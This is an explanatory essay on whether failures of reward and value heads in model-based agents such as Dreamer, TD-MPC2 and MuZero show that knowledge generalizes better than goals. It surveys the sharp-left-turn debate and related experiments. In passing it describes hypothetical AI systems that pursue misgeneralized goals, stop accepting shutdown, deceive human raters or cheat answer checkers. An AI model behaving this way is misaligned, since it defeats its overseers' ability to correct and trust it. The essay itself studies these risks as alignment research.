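# Do reward and value failures in model-based agents show that knowledge generalizes better than goals?

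## The parts of a model-based agent and the inference drawn from their failures

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot. It receives a number called the reward after each action and gradually learns to collect more reward. Some agents learn only which actions to take. A model-based agent also learns to predict the effects of its actions, and uses those predictions to plan ahead or to train the part that chooses its actions.

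Model-based agents interest people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In most neural networks, information about the world and whatever steers the behaviour are mixed together in the same weights. A model-based agent seems to separate them more clearly, because one learned part predicts what happens next and other learned parts predict how much reward is available. A researcher can therefore put the agent in an unfamiliar environment and see which part fails. If the reward predictions go wrong while the predictions of events stay accurate, that looks like support for the generalization thesis, the claim that an AI's capabilities, including its world knowledge, keep working further from training than its intended goals do. Drawing a general conclusion about AI from a failure in one part of a small agent requires several assumptions,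 which are hard to state without first knowing what the parts are and how they learn.

### The coin game and its notation

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version in which the coin is always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and everything else gives 0. Their agents had no dynamics model, but a model-based agent could play the same game.

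The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each step the game is in a state $s$ (where the character, the enemies and the coin are) and the agent takes an action $a$, say a jump. The transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$. The reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the immediate reward. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule for choosing actions, and training looks for a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

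$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast future reward fades. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return an agent can expect from state $s$ onward if it follows $\pi$. Values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V^\pi(s') \,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ supplies the action and $P$ supplies the next state. The value of a state therefore depends on what gives reward, how the game works, and how the agent plays. If $\gamma$ is 0.997 and the agent will touch the coin 40 steps from now, the value of its present state is $10 \times 0.997^{40}$, about 8.87. Many papers instead use the action-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the same quantity with the first action fixed.

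### What each part computes and what it learns from

An agent starts with none of these functions. It gets pixels and a score, and has to estimate the rest. A hat, as in $\hat r$ or $\hat V$, marks a learned estimate. Two families of agents, Dreamer and TD-MPC, show the common way to divide up the work. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Dreamer, which learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes an agent for continuous control tasks, such as moving the joints of a simulated robot. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), a work on robot control, still builds on the same parts.

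The first part, the encoder, turns an observation, such as a screen image, into a short list of numbers that serves as the agent's internal state. Papers often write this as $z$ to distinguish it from the true state, but $s$ will do for both where the difference doesn't matter. Dreamer 3 trains its encoder together with a decoder that redraws the screen from the internal state, so the state must keep most of what the screen shows. TD-MPC2 has no decoder. Its encoder learns from how well the other parts can predict the next internal state, the reward and the value, so it can drop details that help with none of those. When Hafner and his co-authors stopped different training signals from shaping the internal state, they found that Dreamer's performance depended mostly on redrawing the screen and much less on predicting reward and value.

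The dynamics model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), describes training this model as ordinary supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its right answer. Each step of play supplies an answer because the agent records the state, the action, the reward and the state that followed. Running the model repeatedly on its own output gives an imagined trajectory. The advantage over real play is that the agent can try a jump, return to the same state, and try standing still instead.

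The reward head predicts the immediate reward, and it learns from the rewards the environment gave. In the coin game, those are a long run of zeros, followed by a 10 if the agent succeeds. Moerland and colleagues note that the reward function is technically part of the model too, and is usually the easier part to learn because it adds only one number to the prediction.

The value head, or critic, predicts the total future reward from a state under a given policy. No record of one step contains that total, so the value head learns largely from its own later estimates. In the simplest version, which TD-MPC2 uses, the training target for a step is the recorded reward plus $\gamma$ times the estimate for the next state, with a slowly updated copy of the value head supplying that estimate. Dreamer blends targets of different lengths. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview,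 gives the blend in this form:

$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat r_t + \gamma\left((1-\lambda)\,\hat V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right)$$

This equals the one-step target when $\lambda = 0$. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the target depends more on the rewards along the whole trajectory and less on the value head's intermediate estimates.

The hat on the rewards in that formula marks them as predictions. Dreamer 3 trains its value head mainly on imagined trajectories, where the reward head predicts the rewards, and gives a smaller weight (0.3 against 1) to replayed real experience with real rewards. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents its successor, Dreamer 4, which trains in phases. The dynamics model first learns from video, much of which can lack any record of the player's actions. The reward head and an initial policy then learn from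 recorded play with rewards attached. The value head is added after that and trains only on imagined trajectories, with the shared network beneath it frozen. Any mistakes the reward head makes on those trajectories therefore become part of what the value head learns.

### How the parts produce an action

TD-MPC2 plans. At every step it samples many candidate action sequences, rolls each one forward through the dynamics model for $H$ steps (the horizon), and scores it by adding up the predicted rewards and then the predicted value of wherever the sequence ends:

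$$\text{score} = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h\, \hat r(s_h,a_h) \;+\; \gamma^H\, \hat V(s_H)$$

(Hansen and colleagues write $Q$ in the last term because their value head also takes an action as input.) The planner shifts its sampling toward the sequences that score well, repeats this a fixed number of times, then carries out the first action and starts over.

If the coin game has a planning horizon of 16 steps and the coin is 40 steps away, the predicted rewards are zero for every candidate sequence, because none reaches the coin in time. Any difference in score between good and bad plans must then come from the value head. If its estimates are right, running to the right for 16 steps scores about 8.87, standing still for 16 steps and running afterwards scores about 8.45, and jumping into a pit scores 0. Once the coin is within 16 steps, the reward head also affects the scores directly, because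 some candidate sequences now include touching the coin.

Dreamer looks ahead during training. It generates imagined trajectories (16 steps long in Dreamer 3, with $\gamma$ at 0.997), scores them with the reward and value heads, and adjusts its policy, or actor, toward the actions that did better than expected. When Dreamer 3 plays the real game, it samples actions straight from the policy without lookahead. An error in its reward or value head therefore changes behaviour only through what the policy has already learned, whereas in TD-MPC2 such an error can change the next action directly.

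### Off distribution

A training distribution is the mix of situations in the training data, including how often each occurs. Distribution shift is any change in that mix between training and use. An agent is off distribution when it meets situations that were absent or rare in the training data.

The shift between training and testing can take very different forms. CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of games in which a program generates each level. In *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2024) used a common test on four of these games. They trained agents on 200 levels and tested them on the full range the generator can produce. The test levels are new but come from the same generator and share the same regularities. Langosco and colleagues changed one of CoinRun's regularities by putting the coin at a random spot in the test levels, so reaching the coin was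 no longer the same as reaching the right-hand wall.

Coverage is how much of the space of states and actions the training data include. A million steps of play can have poor coverage if they all repeat the same few situations, and coverage can be good in one respect and absent in another. In the coin game, the training levels contain many arrangements of jumps, falls and enemies, but never a coin in the middle of a level. Broader coverage in the missing respect can change what an agent learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later coped with coins anywhere in the level.

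Now suppose the model-based agent, trained with every coin at the wall, finds a coin halfway along. Its dynamics model correctly predicts where each jump will land. Its reward head predicts 0 for touching the coin and 10 for touching the bare wall. Its value head predicts higher values the further right the character stands. A planner with these three parts will steer skilfully past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had no dynamics model, generally did the same. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent acts competently off distribution but towards something other than the intended goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would instead show a failure of capability.

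### The inference

An agent's behaviour can show that its goal misgeneralized without showing what went wrong inside it. In a model-based agent, a researcher can read each part's predictions separately, and the argument that knowledge generalizes better than goals starts from those predictions. In this argument, "learned objective" means whatever outcome the trained agent's behaviour is actually directed at, which may differ from the reward it was trained on.

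1. Off distribution, the reward head or the value head fails before the dynamics model does.
2. The reward and value heads are the agent's learned objective, and the dynamics model is its world knowledge.
3. The comparison is fair. The dynamics model did not hold up merely because it had more data, better coverage, an easier quantity to predict or a gentler test.
4. So learned objectives generalize worse than world knowledge.
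5. The same holds for more capable systems, including systems with a different design.

Premise 4 is a conclusion from the first three. It has its own number because premise 5 builds on it, and because someone could accept it for small game-playing agents without accepting premise 5.

Premise 2 has some support in the literature. Langosco and colleagues write that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond" to understanding the environment's dynamics and its reward function. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) illustrate an agent with internally represented goals using PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer that plans with a learned dynamics model and a learned reward head. They count the reward head as containing goals when it has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes. They also argue that the distinction matters for safety.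 A better dynamics model would normally make an agent less prone to blunders, but it can make things worse if the reward head is systematically biased, because the agent then plans more competently toward the wrong thing.

Even if every observation behind premise 1 is accurate, there remains the matter of how much it should move anyone. An observation supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio measures this. Write $E$ for the observation, here that the reward or value head failed first, and $H$ for the claim, here that learned objectives generalize worse than world knowledge. The ratio is then

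$$\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the observation is no evidence either way. If the reward head in the coin game would have failed first whether or not objectives generally generalize poorly, both probabilities are high and the ratio is close to 1. Both probabilities also depend on background assumptions about the instruments and on the experimental setup, including where the coins were in training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses that evidence of every kind depends on such conditions. A supplement to that entry, *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, explains that the size of either probability alone is irrelevant. A result that would be rare under both hypotheses can still be strong evidence if it is much rarer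 under one of them.

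## What the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment says

The best-known versions of the generalization thesis come from 2022 essays by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky included it in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster, and Nate Soares devoted *A central AI alignment problem* to it. Both were writing about a future AI capable enough to threaten the world, not reward heads in small agents, and some of their reasons concern things that no small agent could show.

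### Soares's statement

Soares expects some AI to eventually generalize far enough beyond its training to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He calls this a "sharp left turn". He predicts that the system's alignment, meaning whatever made it act as its developers wanted, will not generalize along with its capabilities.

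He illustrates this with an imaginary company whose AI seems easy to direct. It pursues objectives that its operators describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, refrains from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answers moral questions as well as it answers others. After its capabilities jump, the training that stopped it from convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely still works, but the training that made it accept shutdown no longer does.

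Soares's explanation is that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well", a state that a process tends to reach from many different starting points. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so they lead toward a similar general competence. But that competence doesn't determine what the system uses it for. A skilled planner can aim at coins or at walls, and becoming more skilled doesn't push it toward the coins. He also thinks that growing competence damages any existing alignment. For example, most objectives are easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so a better planner has more reason to get around a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

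His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves behind, including copies in its relatives. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, which served fitness well enough in their environment. Modern humans can reason about fitness explicitly, but they still invented condoms, and few want to replace the enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction.

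Soares applies the claim only once capabilities have begun to generalize very well. A later review, *Sharp Left Turn*, stresses that the claim is about a mechanism, and that many readers mistake it for the observation that capabilities have so far generalized more than alignment. Soares listed in advance some evidence that wouldn't persuade him, such as a language model that does as well on moral questions as on others. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't specify the thresholds beforehand.

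### Four claims under one slogan

People who say that capabilities generalize further than alignment can mean at least four things:

- (a) Range: accurate beliefs keep working in a wider range of situations than good goals do.
- (b) Selection: a single training process tends to produce general capabilities, and tends not to produce the goals its designers intended.
- (c) Correction: experience corrects false beliefs but leaves unintended goals alone.
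- (d) Pressure: goals that serve well enough under weak optimization break under strong optimization, and beliefs don't.

Soares's attractor argument is about selection, and his remarks on shutdown are mostly about pressure. Yudkowsky adds the argument about correction. The range claim is the most natural reading of the slogan, but it has the least support in both texts.

### Range

The argument for the range claim starts from the premise that the world follows consistent laws. Two and two make four everywhere, and the same physics underlies every observation, including misleading ones. A learner can therefore pick up arithmetic from many examples that aren't about arithmetic. Human values seem more like the product of one species' history, with no short set of laws behind them. If training favours simple solutions, a learner should come to model the world well sooner than it models what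 people want.

This is a reason to think good goals are hard to acquire, but it doesn't follow that a good goal, once acquired, stops working in unfamiliar places. Honesty applies in a strange city as much as at home, while much of what a person knows about streets and shops does not. In the coin game, the goal of touching the coin makes sense in every level that has a coin. If someone changes the gravity, that goal is still right, even though the agent's predictions about jumps are now wrong. The ability to learn new facts does carry over almost anywhere, but it is different from the facts already learned.

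### Selection

Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly it does at the training task. General capability lowers almost any loss, and the same argument holds for raising reward. Defenders of the selection claim give examples. Suppose engineers want a model to memorize weather records but train it on Spanish Wikipedia by mistake. The model won't learn the weather records, but it will still learn from the text it was given. Or suppose a model learns to cheat the program that checks its answers to mathematics problems, which also takes skill if the checker is good.

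So a flawed training setup still teaches competence. An intended goal is harder to teach, because the setup has to reward exactly that goal, and real setups have flaws their designers never noticed. If human raters slightly prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, a model that values sincerity will score a little worse than one that values pleasing people, and training will favour the second model.

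The coin game has a milder version of this problem, because training never distinguishes between the two possible goals, reaching the coin and reaching the wall. Training does distinguish between rival beliefs about how far a jump carries the character, since they predict different landing spots and the wrong one is penalized. It fails to distinguish between beliefs only on matters it leaves out, such as what happens when the character touches a coin halfway through the level. The selection claim therefore assumes that training leaves goals unsettled more often, or more harmfully, than it does beliefs.

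A goal that nobody intended can generalize widely. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) compares this general solution with one confined to the narrow task, which a model can learn if an extra loss term encourages it. The general solution reached a lower loss and was more robust to perturbation. This fits the selection claim and is some evidence against the view that goals as such don't carry over to new situations.

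One objection is that alignment has a loss function too. Developers can train a model on human preferences, and this seems to need relatively little data. A language model needs billions of words to become competent, and then perhaps thousands of human judgements to point it at a task. Yudkowsky answers that the ratings are only a proxy for what developers want. A system can earn the same high rating by doing good work or by deceiving the rater. Human raters also make systematic mistakes, so the model that best predicts their ratings will predict the mistakes as well. How much this matters depends on how often ratings fail to match the quality of the conduct, which can't be determined from the argument alone.

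### Correction

Yudkowsky expresses the third claim by saying that "reality hits back" at a wrong belief. A false belief leads to predictions that fail, and learning then corrects the belief. No similar process corrects a goal that fits the training signal on the cases seen so far but departs from the designers' wishes elsewhere. He writes that the choice of what to pursue has "unbounded degrees of freedom", and a system can settle on any of many goals that it would endorse on reflection.

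Even without a trainer, a model can discover that a belief is false by acting on it, but it may have no similar way to discover that its values are wrong by human standards. For example, a model might learn, from an accident in its training data, that logarithms nearly always begin with the digit 2. If it uses this habit to design a bridge and the simulated bridge does badly in a storm, the model looks for the error, finds it, and stops trusting the habit. Another model might learn to value kindness mixed with making people dependent on it. It may notice the desire for dependence and dislike it, but it may equally dislike the kindness, because it judges its desires by its other desires. If it judges them wrongly by human standards, no failed simulation exposes the mistake.

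Suppose the agent in the coin game keeps learning in levels where the coin is halfway along. If it walks to the wall, it gets no reward there, which corrects its reward head as directly as anything corrects its dynamics model. The asymmetry appears only when the reward labels stop arriving or reward the wrong thing. Labels for what happened next arrive automatically, while someone has to supply the labels for what people wanted. The correction claim is therefore partly about the supply of labels, and it would weaken wherever developers could keep supplying good ones.

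### Pressure

Strong optimization means searching hard for options that score well. Suppose developers use human approval as the score, as a stand-in for what they really want. Nearly everyone grants that approval is an imperfect measure, and the usual plan is to watch for failures and repair them. Pessimists reply that the developers' way of noticing failures steers the whole project, which makes it the real feedback signal, and that it is imperfect too. People often can't tell that something has gone wrong, even afterwards, so repairs would remove only the failures they can see.

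The main reply is that feedback changes a system, but the system need not pursue that feedback. If developers penalize every lie they catch, they might get an honest system, even though a successful liar could in principle score higher. On this view, developers should ask which habits a feedback signal builds instead of whether the signal is safe to maximize. The two sides also disagree about how bad human judgement is. People contradict themselves about what they want, but mostly in borderline cases, and hardly anyone would approve a plan they understood would kill them.

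Some arithmetic shows why harder search makes a given error worse. Let a planner score $n$ candidate plans, where each score is the plan's true worth plus an error:

$$\hat U_i = U_i + \epsilon_i$$

Suppose all the plans are equally good. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chosen plan's expected error is about $1.5\sigma$ for 10 candidates and about $3.2\sigma$ for 1,000, so searching more plans makes the planner overestimate its chosen plan by more on average.

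An error has the same effect on the sum whether it lies in the reward head, the value head or the dynamics model. A planner that searches hard will also find plans whose consequences the dynamics model predicts too favourably. The pressure claim therefore needs a further reason why goals would break and beliefs wouldn't. The correction argument can provide one, because the agent can detect when a plan based on false physics fails, while a plan based on the wrong goal may go exactly as the agent expected.

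### The case that alignment generalizes further

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of this dispute, Steven Byrnes (2025) treats Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope as the main representatives of the other side.

Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities, because judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Checking a proof, for example, is usually easier than finding one. Most people can tell whether an imagined situation would be good, but far fewer could bring it about. Young children know what they want, even in situations that are new to them, long before they can reliably get it. He adds that an uncertain judge can safely default to assuming that an unfamiliar outcome is bad, while an agent has no such default because it sometimes has to explore to succeed.

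Millidge's engineering evidence concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it on the scores. A reward model is often only a small network, or even a single linear layer, on top of a large model that already represents the text's meaning. Millidge thinks this works because people write about their values constantly, so a model that learns to predict human writing also learns those values, largely as a by-product. How well reward models generalize in tests is a separate question.

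This is a serious problem for the range claim and for any version of the selection claim that depends on human values being too complicated to learn. It is a weaker objection to Soares, who expected AI systems to become good at moral questions before their alignment failed, since a system can know what people want and use that knowledge for something else. Millidge also concedes a good deal to the pressure claim by granting that a policy may find flaws in a reward model if it optimizes directly against it without restraint, especially when the policy is much more powerful than the reward model.

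Millidge also makes a different comparison from the one behind the inference about component failures. He compares judging with acting, which in a model-based agent means comparing the reward head with the policy or the planner. The inference compares the reward or value head with the dynamics model, which predicts the next state rather than judging or acting. Judging could be easier than acting, as Millidge claims, even if predicting the next state is easier than both.

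A related reply holds that goals inherit the generalization of the world model. An agent has to describe what it wants in terms of something, and the natural terms are the concepts in its model of the world. When those concepts improve, the goal should improve with them. In Dreamer or TD-MPC2 this is nearly literal, because the reward head takes the encoder's internal state $z$ as its input. Let $c(z)$ be 1 when the character touches a coin and 0 otherwise, and let $w(z)$ be 1 when it reaches the right-hand wall. The reward head might have learned either of these:

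$$\hat r(z) = 10\,c(z) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat r(z) = 10\,w(z)$$

If the encoder recognizes coins in every new level, the first formula works in every new level. The inheritance argument is right about that, and this is evidence against the range claim. But if the encoder also recognizes walls in every new level, the second formula works just as reliably, and the two formulas agree on the training levels. A better world model makes the goal's terms more reliable, but it doesn't determine which terms the goal contains. Defenders of the inheritance argument acknowledge this gap, and they regard finding the right concept in the world model and attaching the goal to it as the central difficulty of aligning neural networks.

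Pope's objection is to the evolution analogy. In most animals, he argues, nearly everything an individual learns disappears when it dies, and only genetic change accumulates. Human culture let learning accumulate as well. Pope puts a human life at about 1.2 billion brain updates per generation, assuming two a second for twenty years. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture would still advance around 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. That explains the sudden rise of human abilities, and AI developers have no comparable reserve to release, because they don't run a learner for billions of steps and then delete it after each small change to its design. (Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast, for instance if AI systems take over AI research.)

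The other half of Pope's objection, which bears more directly on generalization, is that evolution didn't train people in ancient Africa and then deploy the same people in modern cities. People alive today have learned in the modern world since birth, with brains of roughly the same design as their ancestors'. Pope therefore treats ancient and modern humans as two training runs with different data. If he is right, the best-known example of capabilities generalizing further than alignment doesn't involve a trained system going off distribution. Yudkowsky expected readers to find differences between evolution and AI training, and answered that evolution is the only observed case of an optimization process producing general intelligence. That is a good reason to consider the case, but a single case with so many particular features is weak evidence by itself.

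### Byrnes's reconciliation

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He offers a different analogy, in which a human lifetime of learning corresponds to AI training and a designer called Ev corresponds to the programmers. Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to be genetically fit. She gives them brains that learn and innate drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tests them in the Africa of that time, is satisfied, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control.

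Humans still have the drives Ev installed. Byrnes cites Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace for the view that she should be fairly pleased, since humans haven't gone extinct and most of them still want children. But he argues that she would also be surprised. The people she made kept producing ideas, selecting the ones that held up, and building on them. They created their own distribution shift by giving themselves options that her tests never included. Their methods of inquiry kept working after this shift because the world still provided evidence of what is true and which plans work, but it provided no such evidence of what Ev would have wanted.

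Byrnes thinks the answer depends on how far an AI runs this cycle by itself. In his view, Millidge and Pope have a strong case when people supervise each step. People have opinions about things nobody can do yet, such as making a super-plague, so an AI that learns their preferences has guidance on actions well beyond its own abilities. It can also ask when it is unsure. Soares and Yudkowsky have the stronger case when an AI discovers and builds on new ideas alone for a long time, because its motives then have to survive repeated changes in its concepts and options. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available AI models didn't run the full cycle to any significant degree, but he expected later ones to.

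He considers ways the optimists might still be right about autonomous systems. An AI might apply its inventiveness only to its task and never to rethinking its own motives. He regards this idea as neither safe by default nor doomed. Developers might also do better than Ev, since they can inspect the system's internals, watch it as it runs, and try to set its motives directly. He takes this seriously but leans pessimistic. In his account, much of the disagreement is therefore about how closely people will supervise AI, which measurements of today's networks cannot settle.

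### What a frozen network can bear on

Researchers usually test generalization by fixing a network's weights after training and running the agent in new situations. The range claim is about this kind of generalization, so the failure of one component before another can count for or against it.

The selection claim is about what training produced, so it applies to a frozen network. A component failure can also be evidence about this claim, but only with more information. The claim predicts goal misgeneralization, such as an agent running skilfully to the wall. A reward head that outputs meaningless noise in new levels has merely stopped working, which is a different kind of failure.

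A failure in a frozen network cannot support the correction claim, because the network's weights no longer change in response to errors. If its dynamics model predicts accurately in a new level, it could already do so when training ended, and experience in that level did not correct it.

A researcher can test the pressure claim on fixed weights by changing how hard the planner searches, say from 10 candidate plans to 1,000. Running the same planner on familiar and unfamiliar levels doesn't test the claim, because the pressure stays roughly constant. Soares's prediction is about a system whose abilities are still growing, so a reward head that fails in a frozen game-playing agent is relevant to it mainly through the selection claim.

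## Which components have been seen to fail off distribution

Some published experiments seem to fit premise 1, that the reward or value head fails before the dynamics model does, and others seem to contradict it. The results depend heavily on what changed between training and testing, because a new reward function and an unfamiliar situation test different parts of an agent.

### Reusing an agent on a new task

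Much of the evidence that dynamics knowledge carries over comes from transfer learning, in which an agent trains on one task and uses what it learned to help with another. In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) asked which parts of a model-based agent help with the new task. Their agent was a variant of MuZero, a DeepMind program that chooses moves by searching a tree of predicted futures. It has a dynamics model, heads that predict reward and value, and a policy that suggests which moves to search first.

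The agent first explored without a task, rewarded only for novelty. A fixed network with random weights turned each screen into numbers, which the agent tried to predict. Its reward was the size of its prediction error, which tends to be large on screens it has seldom seen. Walker and colleagues then replaced this reward with an ordinary task reward and let the agent keep learning. They kept all of the agent's trained parts in some runs and reset some parts to random weights in others.

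One environment was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, such as gathering resources and building tools. A program generates a new map for every episode. After 150 million steps of exploration and one million steps with the task reward, the agent that kept everything reached a reward of 12.7, against 8.5 for an agent trained for only the last million steps. Most of the benefit came from keeping the old policy and dynamics model. Keeping the old reward and value heads made no visible difference.

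This result shouldn't count as evidence for premise 1, even though the knowledge was worth keeping and the objective wasn't. The old reward head had learned to predict novelty, but the new task rewarded achievements. Even if the head had predicted novelty perfectly on every new map, it would have been useless, because the experimenters had changed what it needed to predict. They hadn't changed this for the dynamics model, which faced new maps from the same generator. A test of how a reward head generalizes has to keep the reward rule fixed and change the situation, so that the old head's predictions can be checked against the rule it was trained on.

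The scores were also taken after the further training, so they measure how good a starting point the old weights were, not how accurate the old predictions were before that training. Walker and colleagues had a sensible reason for this choice, since resetting part of an agent without further training would ruin its performance whatever that part had contained.

Results from Walker and colleagues' other two environments suggest that dynamics knowledge transfers less generally than the Crafter result implies. RoboDesk simulates a robot arm at a desk with a fixed set of objects, so only the reward changed between the two phases. The agent that had explored first learned nine tasks faster than an agent trained from scratch, but ended up no better at them. Meta-World also simulates a robot arm, but its test tasks included objects that were absent during exploration. There, the early advantage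 over an agent trained from scratch was small and disappeared by about 20 million of roughly 85 million frames. Walker and colleagues suspect that only knowledge about the arm itself carried over, and that this wasn't enough to help much. Dynamics knowledge therefore transferred poorly in the one environment where the dynamics had partly changed, although it transferred well where they had stayed the same.

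A second transfer experiment found some use for old reward and value heads. Sasso, Sabatelli and Wiering (2021), in *Fractional Transfer Learning for Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the first version of Dreamer on several simulated bodies at once, such as a running two-legged "cheetah" and a swinging pendulum, and then moved it to a new body. They copied most of the dynamics model whole. For the last layer of the reward and value heads, they added a fraction $\omega$ of the old weights to fresh random ones:

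$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{random}} + \omega\, W_{\text{old}}$$

With $\omega = 0$ none of the last layer carries over, and with $\omega = 1$ all of it would. On Hopper, a one-legged body, an agent that had trained on three other bodies averaged a return of 1,585 with $\omega = 0$ and 5,538 with $\omega = 0.2$. An agent without any transfer averaged 1,340. Each average comes from three runs, and the runs averaging 5,538 had a standard deviation of 4,720, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. The best value of $\omega$ also varied across bodies, and on the single pendulum $\omega = 0$ did better than $\omega = 0.2$.

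Sasso and his co-authors decided in advance to copy the whole dynamics model, because all the bodies shared one physics engine, and they never tried copying only a fraction of it. Their experiment therefore can't show that 100% of the dynamics is worth reusing but only about 20% of the objective. On Ant, a four-legged body, every transferred agent did clearly worse than one trained from scratch. The researchers attribute this to differences in both movement and reward, and suggest that copying only part of the dynamics model might have avoided the damage.

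### New situations under the same reward rules

Procgen, the suite that includes CoinRun, is closer to the right test because the same things earn reward on its new levels as in training. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of 16 games and tested it on unseen levels without further learning. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), plain MuZero averaged 0.50, while a similar agent without a dynamics model or planning averaged 0.36.

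They then trained MuZero to predict its own future internal states as an extra objective, and the average rose to 0.64. Even among agents that scored equally well on the training levels, those with an extra objective of this kind generally did better on new ones. This objective gives the encoder and the dynamics model more to learn from but adds no new information about reward. The result is some evidence that plain MuZero's knowledge, and not only its objective, limited its performance on new levels. It isn't conclusive, because the reward and value heads take the internal state as input and would also benefit from a better one. Anand and colleagues measured game scores, not the error of each component, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

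The same agents did much worse on new tasks in Meta-World. MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts on ten training tasks and in 26.5% on the test tasks. With 45 training tasks, the figures were 77.2% and 17.7%. Training the agent to redraw the screen as well made almost no difference. Anand and colleagues suggest explanations that involve both the agent's objective and its knowledge. The agent had to discover what the new tasks rewarded, since nobody had told it. Its dynamics model may also have seen too little outside the training tasks, and may have learned to represent mainly the features those tasks needed.

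Anand and colleagues describe task generalization as a change of reward under the same dynamics, but Walker and several of the same co-authors later treated the Meta-World test tasks as a change of dynamics too, because the objects are new. If they are right, a fall from 97.6% to 26.5% could come from the reward component, the dynamics component, or both.

A robotics experiment from 2025 provides the most direct evidence for premise 1. Tang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *RoboScape-R*, trained robot policies inside a learned video model, which predicts the next camera image from the robot's actions. The policy also needs a reward, and they compared four ways of computing one:

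- a hand-written rule that reads the true positions of objects from a simulator;
- a reward head attached to the video model's internal state;
- a separate small network that looks at the images;
- their own method, in which a second video model reads the instruction and generates a picture of the finished task, and the reward depends on how closely the current image resembles that picture (with a bonus when the first model predicts that the task is done).

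All four rewards were plotted along a successful attempt to pick up an object and place it in a container. The task was the same, but the scene was outside the training data. The rule and the generated picture both gave sensible rewards. Two learned reward components failed, the separate network more badly than the reward head.

This evidence is still thin. The plot shows a single trajectory. Tang and colleagues show example frames of the video model's predictions in new scenes but report no error measurements, so it isn't clear how well the dynamics held up. They attribute the separate network's failure to its lack of training on the new scene, but the video models hadn't trained on that scene either, so this can't be the whole explanation.

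The paper's own method is also evidence against a simple version of the premise, because its reward comes from learned models and it kept working in the new scene. This fits the inheritance argument, since a goal expressed as a picture from the world model should hold up about as well as the world model does. How a designer connects the reward to the agent's knowledge may therefore matter a lot, and a weak reward head may be poor evidence about learned rewards in general.

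### Dynamics models that fail

A dynamics model can also fail when the objective is correct. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tests in which the researchers supply the goal, so there is no learned reward or value head to fail. Each model learns from recordings of an expert doing one task. A planner then uses the model to reach a target state for a different task, scoring candidate plans by how close to the target they are predicted to end.

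In Push-T, one of the original tasks, the agent moves around a flat surface and pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. In the matching test, Avoid-T, it has to move to a corner without touching the block. The agent has been in those positions and moved in those directions before, but it has rarely seen the two combined, because an expert who is far from the block nearly always moves towards it. Nam and colleagues checked statistically that every element of their eight tests fell within the training range and that only the combinations were unusual, so this is a gap in the training data's coverage.

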